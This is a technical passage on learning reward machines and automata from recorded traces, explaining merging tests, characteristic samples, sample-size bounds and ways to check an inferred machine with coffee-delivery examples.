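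Alergia, which Carrasco and Oncina published in 1994, merges two nodes of a prefix tree if their frequencies are similar enough. Baumgartner and Verwer state its test as follows. If a continuation occurred f₁ times in n₁ visits to one node and f₂ times in n₂ visits to another, the nodes are different if

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| > √(½ ln(2/α)) × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂).

The user chooses α, and the chance of wrongly separating two equal frequencies is at most 2α. Folding applies the test to every pair of nodes it joins.

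One can apply the test to a reward machine by counting how often a given label earned a reward of 1. Suppose the office gave this reward on 90 of 100 visits after one coffee and on 35 of 50 after two. The frequencies, 0.9 and 0.7, differ by 0.2. With α = 0.05, the threshold is 1.358 × (0.1 + 0.141), or about 0.33, so the nodes can be merged. With ten times as many visits and the same frequencies, the threshold falls to 0.10 and the nodes must stay separate.

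The test therefore merges nodes whenever data are scarce. If both nodes have seven visits or fewer, the threshold is above 1, so the test merges them even if the reward is always 1 at one node and always 0 at the other. On X, where no node has more than four visits, Alergia would merge everything into one state. For deterministic rewards, ordinary merging uses the data far better, because a single contradiction separates two nodes.

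The choice of which frequencies to compare also matters. Alergia was designed for automata that generate sequences, so it counts how often each label comes next. In a reinforcement-learning log, those counts partly reflect the agent's policy. Two nodes could end up in separate states just because the agent usually turned left after one and right after the other. Dohmen and colleagues avoid this by applying a test of the same form to the rewards that follow a given label. However, their algorithm is based on L* and collects its samples by acting in the environment.

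### Regular decision processes

In a regular decision process, a hidden automaton determines how likely each observation and reward is. *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (Cipollone, Jonsson and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that recovers this automaton from a fixed set of episodes, then finds a policy with any standard offline method.

The part that infers the automaton, AdaCT-H, works forward through the time steps:

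1. Take the states found for the present time step and extend each by every recorded pair of an action and an observation. Each extension is a candidate state.
2. Collect everything that happened in the rest of the episode after each candidate.
3. Compare these continuations with those of the states already accepted for the next time step. The distance is the largest difference in the frequency of any beginning of a continuation.
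4. If the distance to some accepted state is below a threshold, merge the candidate into it. Otherwise, accept the candidate as a new state.

Deb and colleagues give the threshold as √(2 log(8(ARO)^(H−t)/δ) / m), where A, R and O are the numbers of actions, rewards and observations, H − t is the number of steps left, and m is the smaller of the two continuation counts. With enough data, the probability that the result is the smallest correct automaton is at least 1 − 4AOQδ, where Q is the number of states in that automaton.

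For four actions, two rewards, ten observations and 100 states, δ has to be about one in a million for this probability to reach 98%. With ten steps left, the test then needs at least 120 continuations from each candidate to separate them at all, and about 12,000 to detect a difference of 0.1.

The guarantee also depends on how the log came about:

- The recorded agent must have chosen its actions according to the hidden state alone.
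- It must have had some chance of taking every action in every state.
- Any two different states at the same time step must lead to measurably different continuations under its behaviour.

A log that contains only flawless deliveries fails the second condition. Cipollone and colleagues also offer a variant that recovers only the states the recorded agent was likely to reach. A log that covers everything the best policy would do is enough to find a good policy, but the effect of a wrong turn that nobody took remains unknown.

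States may be hard to tell apart even when a random agent generates the traces. In the T-shaped maze of Deb and colleagues, the first observation shows which way to turn at the end of a corridor. Halfway along the corridor, the two possible states differ only in continuations that reach the start or the goal, and each such path has a probability of at most 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. With the numbers above, detecting this difference would take nearly half a million continuations, and that number grows exponentially with the length of the corridor.

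Deb and colleagues therefore compare the frequencies of simple patterns, such as "this observation occurs at some later point", instead of exact paths. This counts all the paths back to the start together, and in a long episode their total probability approaches 1. The threshold also falls, because it depends on the number of patterns instead of the number of possible continuations. With 20 patterns, the minimum number of continuations drops from 120 to 37. The patterns must still distinguish the states.

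They compared this method with FlexFringe, a fast state-merging program whose shortcuts come without such guarantees:

| Environment | FlexFringe: states | FlexFringe: average reward | Patterns: states | Patterns: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shaped maze | 29 | 0.0 | 18 | 4.0 |
| Cookie domain | 220 | 1.0 | 91 | 1.0 |
| Mini-hall | 897 | 0.33 | 5,134 | 0.91 |

In the cookie domain, both automata led to an optimal policy. The perfect reward machine has four states, but even the smaller automaton has 91, partly because it also counts time steps.

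### What each method minimises

When a machine no longer has to match every record, "the smallest consistent machine" has to give way to another goal, and the methods replace it in different ways:

| Method | The user sets | What the method looks for |
|---|---|---|
| SAT with errors | the maximum number of errors, K | the fewest states with at most K errors |
| SRMI | the noise bound, ε | the fewest states with every reward within ε of its mean |
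| Prob-IRM | total penalty, rule lengths, maximum number of states | the lowest sum of rule length and penalties |
| Alergia | the strictness of the test, α | no overall optimum; it merges until no pair passes |
| AdaCT-H | the failure probability, δ | the true automaton's states, by testing each candidate |

SAT with errors and SRMI can still prove that no smaller machine meets their conditions, but the proof is only as reliable as the choice of K or ε. Both methods treat all records alike, so they can dismiss a rare event as easily as a sensor fault. Prob-IRM can give uncertain traces less weight, but its result depends on a trade-off between rules and errors that cannot be determined from the data. Alergia and AdaCT-H do not require this trade-off, but their tests need many visits to each state.

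Separate evidence, such as a sensor's error rate on known cases, is the best basis for setting the tolerance. Without such evidence, one can run the method with several values and see which machine it keeps returning. In the example with varying delivery rewards, the two-state machine is the smallest for every ε from 0.1 to just under 0.55, while the four-state machine is the smallest only in a narrow range. For the sample with one wrong reward, the minimum falls from three states to two and then to one as K rises from 0 to 2. No value of K stands out, and one cannot tell from four short traces which of the three machines is right.

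## How many traces are enough, and how to check the machine

The sample X leaves one transition of the coffee machine undetermined, and one more trace, coo, would settle it. In a log of thousands of traces, nobody can spot such a gap by eye. Theorists have worked out three kinds of guarantee, based on which traces a log contains, how long they are, and how many there are. Each has conditions that a fixed log often doesn't meet, so anyone who relies on an inferred machine should also test it.

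### Traces that force the right machine

A characteristic sample for a machine is a set of traces from which a given algorithm must recover that machine. Giantamidis and Tripakis define one for merging in the style of RPNI. Their machines attach outputs to states, but the definition carries over to reward machines. It uses three notions:

- The shortest prefix of a state is the shortest label sequence that leads to it, with ties broken alphabetically.
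- The nucleus contains the empty sequence and every shortest prefix extended by one label, so it covers every transition.
- The distinguishing suffix of two states is the shortest sequence that earns different rewards from them.

The sample must contain every sequence in the nucleus, either as a full trace or as the beginning of a longer one. Whenever a shortest prefix and a nucleus sequence lead to different states, the sample must also contain both of them, each followed by the same suffix that distinguishes the two states.

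In the coffee machine that requires fresh coffee after each delivery, the shortest prefixes are the empty sequence for v₀ and c for v₁. The nucleus consists of the empty sequence, c, o, cc and co. The distinguishing suffix is o, which earns 0 from v₀ and 1 from v₁.

| Sequences to keep apart | Traces needed |
|---|---|
| empty and c | o, co |
| empty and cc | o, cco |
| c and o | co, oo |
| c and co | co, coo |

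After removing traces that are prefixes of others, three remain: (oo, 00), (cco, 001) and (coo, 010). RPNI recovers the machine from these three, whichever label is ordered first. The traces in X reach every state and use every transition, but they don't include coo, so they can't distinguish the state after c from the state after co.

A characteristic sample also leaves an exact solver only one possible answer, because the smallest machine consistent with the sample is unique. In any consistent machine, the shortest prefixes must lead to different states. If the machine has only n states, each nucleus sequence can then lead to only one of them, which fixes the whole table. Other merging methods may still fail on such a sample. Giantamidis and Tripakis note that EDSM has no guarantee of finding the correct machine, and when they ran k-tails on a characteristic sample of a four-state machine,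 it returned a machine with eight states for every k above 0.

For n states and k labels, a characteristic sample needs at most (nk + 1)(n + 1) traces. For the coffee machine this bound is 15, though three traces were enough. If only the first delivery earns a reward, the machine has a third state, v₂, for "already rewarded". Both v₀ and v₂ earn 0 on either label, so it takes the two labels co to tell them apart. The sample then grows to seven traces: oo, oco, cco, coco, cooo, cocco and cooco. For random machines with 150 states and 25 inputs and outputs, the samples of Giantamidis and Tripakis had 4,540 traces on average, with about four inputs each. Reward machines usually need longer traces than random machines of the same size, because most of their outputs are 0.

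Adding traces to a sufficient sample does not prevent the learner from finding the right machine, provided their labels are correct. *Inferring Symbolic Automata* (2021) restates this result for DFAs.

### Using the list without knowing the machine

Because the true machine is unknown, one can instead write the list for the inferred machine and check whether the log contains it. If it does, no other machine with the same number of states or fewer fits the log, so either the inferred machine is right or the true one has more states.

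If the log does not contain the machine's whole characteristic sample, the missing traces are worth checking. For example, the smallest machine for the log of successful deliveries, co and cco, has one state and rewards every office visit. Its characteristic sample includes the trace o, which is missing from the log and would show that coffee is required.

A 1978 result from software testing by Tsun Chow covers larger machines too. Inserting all label sequences of up to e labels between each nucleus sequence and the distinguishing suffixes excludes every machine with up to e additional states. For the two-state coffee machine and one additional state, this gives six traces: ooo, oco, ccoo, ccco, cooo and coco. The trace coco would reveal an environment that gives the reward only once. Each further state multiplies the number of traces roughly by the number of labels, so the method is practical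 only for small vocabularies.

Some of the missing traces may be impossible. In the office gridworld, the episode ends at the delivery, so coo cannot occur and no log from that environment can be characteristic for this machine. The best possible result is then a machine that gives the right rewards on every attainable sequence.

### Structure completeness

Wu and colleagues state a different condition for DB-RPNI, their algorithm for partially observable environments. A sample is structure complete if it meets three requirements:

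- State coverage: some trace reaches every state of the true machine.
- Transition coverage: some trace uses every transition.
- Conflict convergence: whenever two recorded beginnings lead to different states, the sample shows that these states produce different outputs for the same input.

This is sufficient because any two nodes that belong to different states already conflict, so they cannot be merged by mistake. The covered transitions also fill every entry in the table.

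This condition is not necessary, because RPNI never compares most of these pairs. It only tests blue nodes against red ones, and when it folds their subtrees together, a clash further down also blocks the merge. Wu and colleagues say that the algorithm needs only enough evidence to prevent incorrect merges, but it sometimes succeeds with less. For example, if the true machine requires fresh coffee, RPNI recovers it from X because it tries the root first, even though no trace separates c from co.

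Conflict convergence is much stricter than the corresponding condition for a characteristic sample, which concerns only pairs that include a shortest prefix. Adding a trace can make the condition fail, because little or nothing follows the trace's last label, yet the full trace must still conflict with every prefix that leads to a different state. In the format of X, no finite log of a machine with two or more states could satisfy the condition, because nothing follows the longest trace. As worded, the condition also fails for states such as v₀ and v₂, whose own outputs agree and which differ only in later outputs. It explains why the algorithm is correct, but it is a poor test of whether a log is good enough.

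### How long the traces must be

The convergence proof of Xu and colleagues requires that episodes can last at least 2^(|M|+1) × (|A| + 1) − 1 steps, where |M| is the number of environment states and |A| the number of states in the true reward machine. The formula comes from three steps:

1. Treat the environment as an automaton that reads labels. The same labels can fit several positions of the agent, so the automaton keeps track of the set of possible positions. There are 2^|M| such sets.
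2. Run this automaton alongside the DFA version of each reward machine, which has one state more than the machine itself.
3. Two DFAs with p and q states that differ at all differ on a sequence of at most p + q − 1 symbols. The inferred machine never has more than |A| states, which gives the formula.

A corridor has four cells, with the coffee machine at one end and the office at the other. The agent starts next to the coffee machine and must move at every step, and the episode continues after a delivery. With a two-state reward machine, the formula gives 2⁵ × 3 − 1 = 95 steps.

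The agent needs only six steps, far fewer than the limit of 95, to distinguish the two coffee machines that fit X. It has to fetch coffee, deliver it, step out of the office and step back in. The limit is too high partly because it counts all sixteen sets of cells. In this corridor, the labels always reveal the agent's cell, so only five sets arise. These are the four single cells and the empty set, which represents sequences that cannot occur. Counting only these five lowers the limit to 29.

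The loop-cutting argument that Shehab and colleagues used for observed policies also works for recorded rewards, and it gives a limit without an exponential term. The shortest sequence that exposes a wrong machine has at most |M| × |A|² steps. That limit is 16 steps for the corridor. For the office gridworld with a two-state machine, it is 432 steps instead of about 2 × 10³³. The 1,000-step episodes in the office experiments are longer than this limit for any machine with up to three states.

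A fixed log can contain thousands of long traces and still lack the six-step trace needed to identify the machine.

### How many randomly drawn traces

The third guarantee depends only on the number of traces in the log. It belongs to probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory, which began with Leslie Valiant's work on classification, according to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

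A machine with n states, k labels and r possible rewards has nk entries in its table. Each entry combines one of n next states with one of r rewards, so there are at most (nr)^(nk) machines. Suppose someone draws traces independently from a fixed source, and call a machine bad if it gets at least one reward wrong on more than a fraction ε of the traces from that source. A bad machine fits one random trace with probability below 1 − ε, and m of them with probability below e^(−εm). Multiplying by the number of machines bounds the chance that any bad machine fits the whole log. This chance is at most δ if

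m ≥ (1/ε) × (nk × ln(nr) + ln(1/δ)).

With ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives:

| States | Labels | Rewards | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 171 |
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 1,902 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 4,854 |
| 2 | 256 | 2 | 14,256 |

The last row uses every combination of the eight events in the office gridworld, and shows that a large vocabulary greatly increases the number of traces needed, even for a tiny machine. The bound holds for any consistent machine with n states, whether or not it is minimal, but a larger machine needs more traces. If the number of states is learned from the data instead of known in advance, one can replace δ with δ/2ⁿ, which adds about 14 traces per state.

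The guarantee applies only to traces from the source that produced the log. Suppose a courier always fetches coffee first, and the log contains 171 of the courier's trips. The one-state machine that rewards every office visit makes no errors on such trips, so the guarantee holds. But it is wrong every time an agent walks straight to the office, because it rewards the visit even though the agent has no coffee.

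Logs from a learning agent may not meet the conditions. According to the PAC survey, an agent's actions influence the data it observes, and the distribution of states shifts when its policy changes. Early and late episodes then come from different distributions. A log that keeps only the traces that contradicted an earlier machine, as in the loop of Xu and colleagues, is not a random sample either.

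### Held-out traces

The easiest check is to set some traces aside before inference and replay them on the finished machine. Because the machine cannot depend on these traces, the number needed does not depend on how many machines are possible. If a machine gets more than 5% of traces wrong, the probability that it replays 59 random ones without error is below 5%, whatever its size. By comparison, the counting bound requires 1,902 traces for a machine with five states and eight labels.

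Giantamidis and Tripakis measure accuracy in three ways. For each trace, strong accuracy is 100% if every output is correct and 0% otherwise, medium accuracy is the share of the trace before the first error, and weak accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct. If the correct outputs are 0012 and the machine gives 0022, the scores are 0%, 50% and 75%.

Strong accuracy is the right measure for rewards because most rewards are 0. A machine that always outputs a reward of 0 has a weak accuracy of 71% on X but a strong accuracy of 25%. On traces with a hundred steps and one nonzero reward each, its weak accuracy would be 99%.

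Held-out traces cannot reveal errors on behaviour the log does not contain, because they come from the same source. They can also miss rare errors. If an error shows up in one trace out of a thousand, it takes about 3,000 held-out traces for a 95% chance of seeing it.

### The number of states as data grow

Inferring a machine from larger and larger parts of the log shows whether its size has settled. With an exact solver, the minimum size never falls as traces are added, and if the labels are correct, it never exceeds the true size. A steady rise therefore means that the added traces contain either new information or noise. Corazza and colleagues warn that noise can make the machine impractically large.

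With merging, by contrast, the machine can shrink as traces are added, because the extra evidence blocks wrong merges. The reward machine of Wu and colleagues, for example, shrank from 218 states to 15 with ten times as much data. If the number of states falls, the smaller log was inadequate, and the larger one may be too.

A minimum state count that stays constant as traces are added is weak evidence that there are enough traces. If the environment rewards only the first delivery, the minimum stays at two states until some trace contains a second delivery. The table can also change while the count stays the same. For example, adding (coo, 011) to X would keep the minimum at two states but replace the machine that RPNI found with the other two-state machine.

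### The shortest trace on which candidates differ

If a solver lists several minimal machines, the next step is to check whether their differences affect the agent's rewards. A breadth-first search can do this for any two of them. It starts from the agent's initial position and both machines' initial states, follows every possible move, and stops at the first move for which the machines give different rewards.

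In the corridor, the search that compares the two reward machines follows a path to the coffee machine, back past the starting cell and on to the office. There, one reward machine returns to v₀ and the other stays in v₁. Leaving the office and re-entering it then earns 0 from the first and 1 from the second. If episodes ended at the delivery, the search would try every possible move without finding a difference, and either reward machine could be used.

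Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, use a search of this kind to decide whether more data from the same policy could ever help. They work with regular decision processes, in which a reward can be part of the observation. In their simplest example, an agent sees a cue, "left" or "right", and can then wait or run. Running reveals the cue again under one model and shows left or right at random under the other. An agent that always waits reaches both of the states that encode the cue, each half of the time, yet its data fit the two models equally well, so collecting more never changes the odds between them.

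Their algorithm first searches using only the actions that the policy takes. If it finds no difference, more data from the same policy cannot settle the question. The algorithm then allows other actions to find the missing experiment, which in this case is to run after a cue. On 3,700 pairs of models, the algorithm agreed with a brute-force comparison of all histories up to a fixed length, and it took 4.65 seconds to rule out any difference across a million pairs of states. Murjani and Patel also tested the assumption behind the offline algorithm of Cipollone and colleagues, that the recorded behaviour distinguishes all states. The assumption failed in three of their four environments, and adding the missing experiment restored it each time.

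The search needs to know which moves are possible. Someone who has only the log can use the moves recorded in it, but the search will then miss differences that appear only after an unrecorded move. The search also compares only the machines on the list. If the true machine has more states than any of them, they can all agree and still be wrong.

### Transitions that no trace supports

A finished table looks equally certain everywhere. To see which entries the traces determine, change the target of one transition at a time and replay the log. The machine for X has four transitions with one alternative target each:

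| Change | Traces that no longer fit |
|---|---|
| c in v₀ stays in v₀ | co, oco, cco |
| o in v₀ goes to v₁ | oo |
| c in v₁ goes to v₀ | cco |
| o in v₁ stays in v₁ | none |

The last transition has no support and should be marked in the table. The two that depend on a single trace are only as reliable as that trace, which matters if the labels or rewards may be wrong. A machine with n states and k labels has nk(n − 1) such changes. With ten states and eight labels there are 720, so the test is fast.

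Entries that no trace uses also need a mark. They are only conventions, such as the self-loops that Ulyantsev and colleagues add or the sink state of RPNI-RM, but readers may mistake them for findings.

The test changes one entry at a time, so it misses alternative machines that differ in two or more entries. A complete list of minimal machines would include these. The test also cannot detect a missing state.

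### Comparison with a reference machine

When a designer has written down the intended reward machine, comparing its diagram with the learned machine's can mislead, because different diagrams can give the same rewards, as in the driving task of Xu and colleagues. The breadth-first search is again the right way to compare the learned machine with this reference. Without the environment, the search would report harmless differences, such as the one on coo in the office gridworld.

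Rewards estimated by averaging noisy data will almost never match the reference exactly, so Murjani and Patel allow a tolerance. If both sets of estimates are within 0.05 of the truth and real differences are at least 0.5, any tolerance between 0.1 and 0.4 gives the right result.

The machine can agree with the reference even when the reference is wrong. For example, the designer may assume that nobody enters the office without coffee, and the log may contain no trace in which someone does. The agreement also holds only for the environment used in the search, so adding a second door to the office can invalidate it.

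### Training a policy

If a simulator or the real environment is available, one can test the inferred machine by training an agent on it and running the agent. The agent looks for the easiest way to earn the machine's rewards, so it tends to find errors that no recorded agent came across, such as the missing coffee requirement in the one-state machine. Any trace on which the predicted and real rewards differ can be added to the log. Without real rewards, a person can still watch the agent and notice that it ignores the coffee machine.

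When checking the machine, an agent's success is weaker evidence than an agent's failure, because errors in the machine that don't affect the best route stay hidden. For example, if the shortest path to the office avoids all decorations, the agent's behavior will never reveal that the machine doesn't prohibit stepping on them.

A wrong machine can pass most of these checks. Suppose an environment rewards only the first delivery, and its log consists of many copies of (oo, 00), (cco, 001) and (coo, 010). The smallest machine that fits has two states and rewards every delivery of fresh coffee. It reproduces all held-out traces, its size never changes, no other two-state machine fits, and every transition has support. A designer's reference would reveal the error on coco, and so would a trained agent, which would keep fetching coffee but be rewarded only once. If neither is available, the best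 remaining warning is that coco is on Chow's list for one additional state but not in the log.
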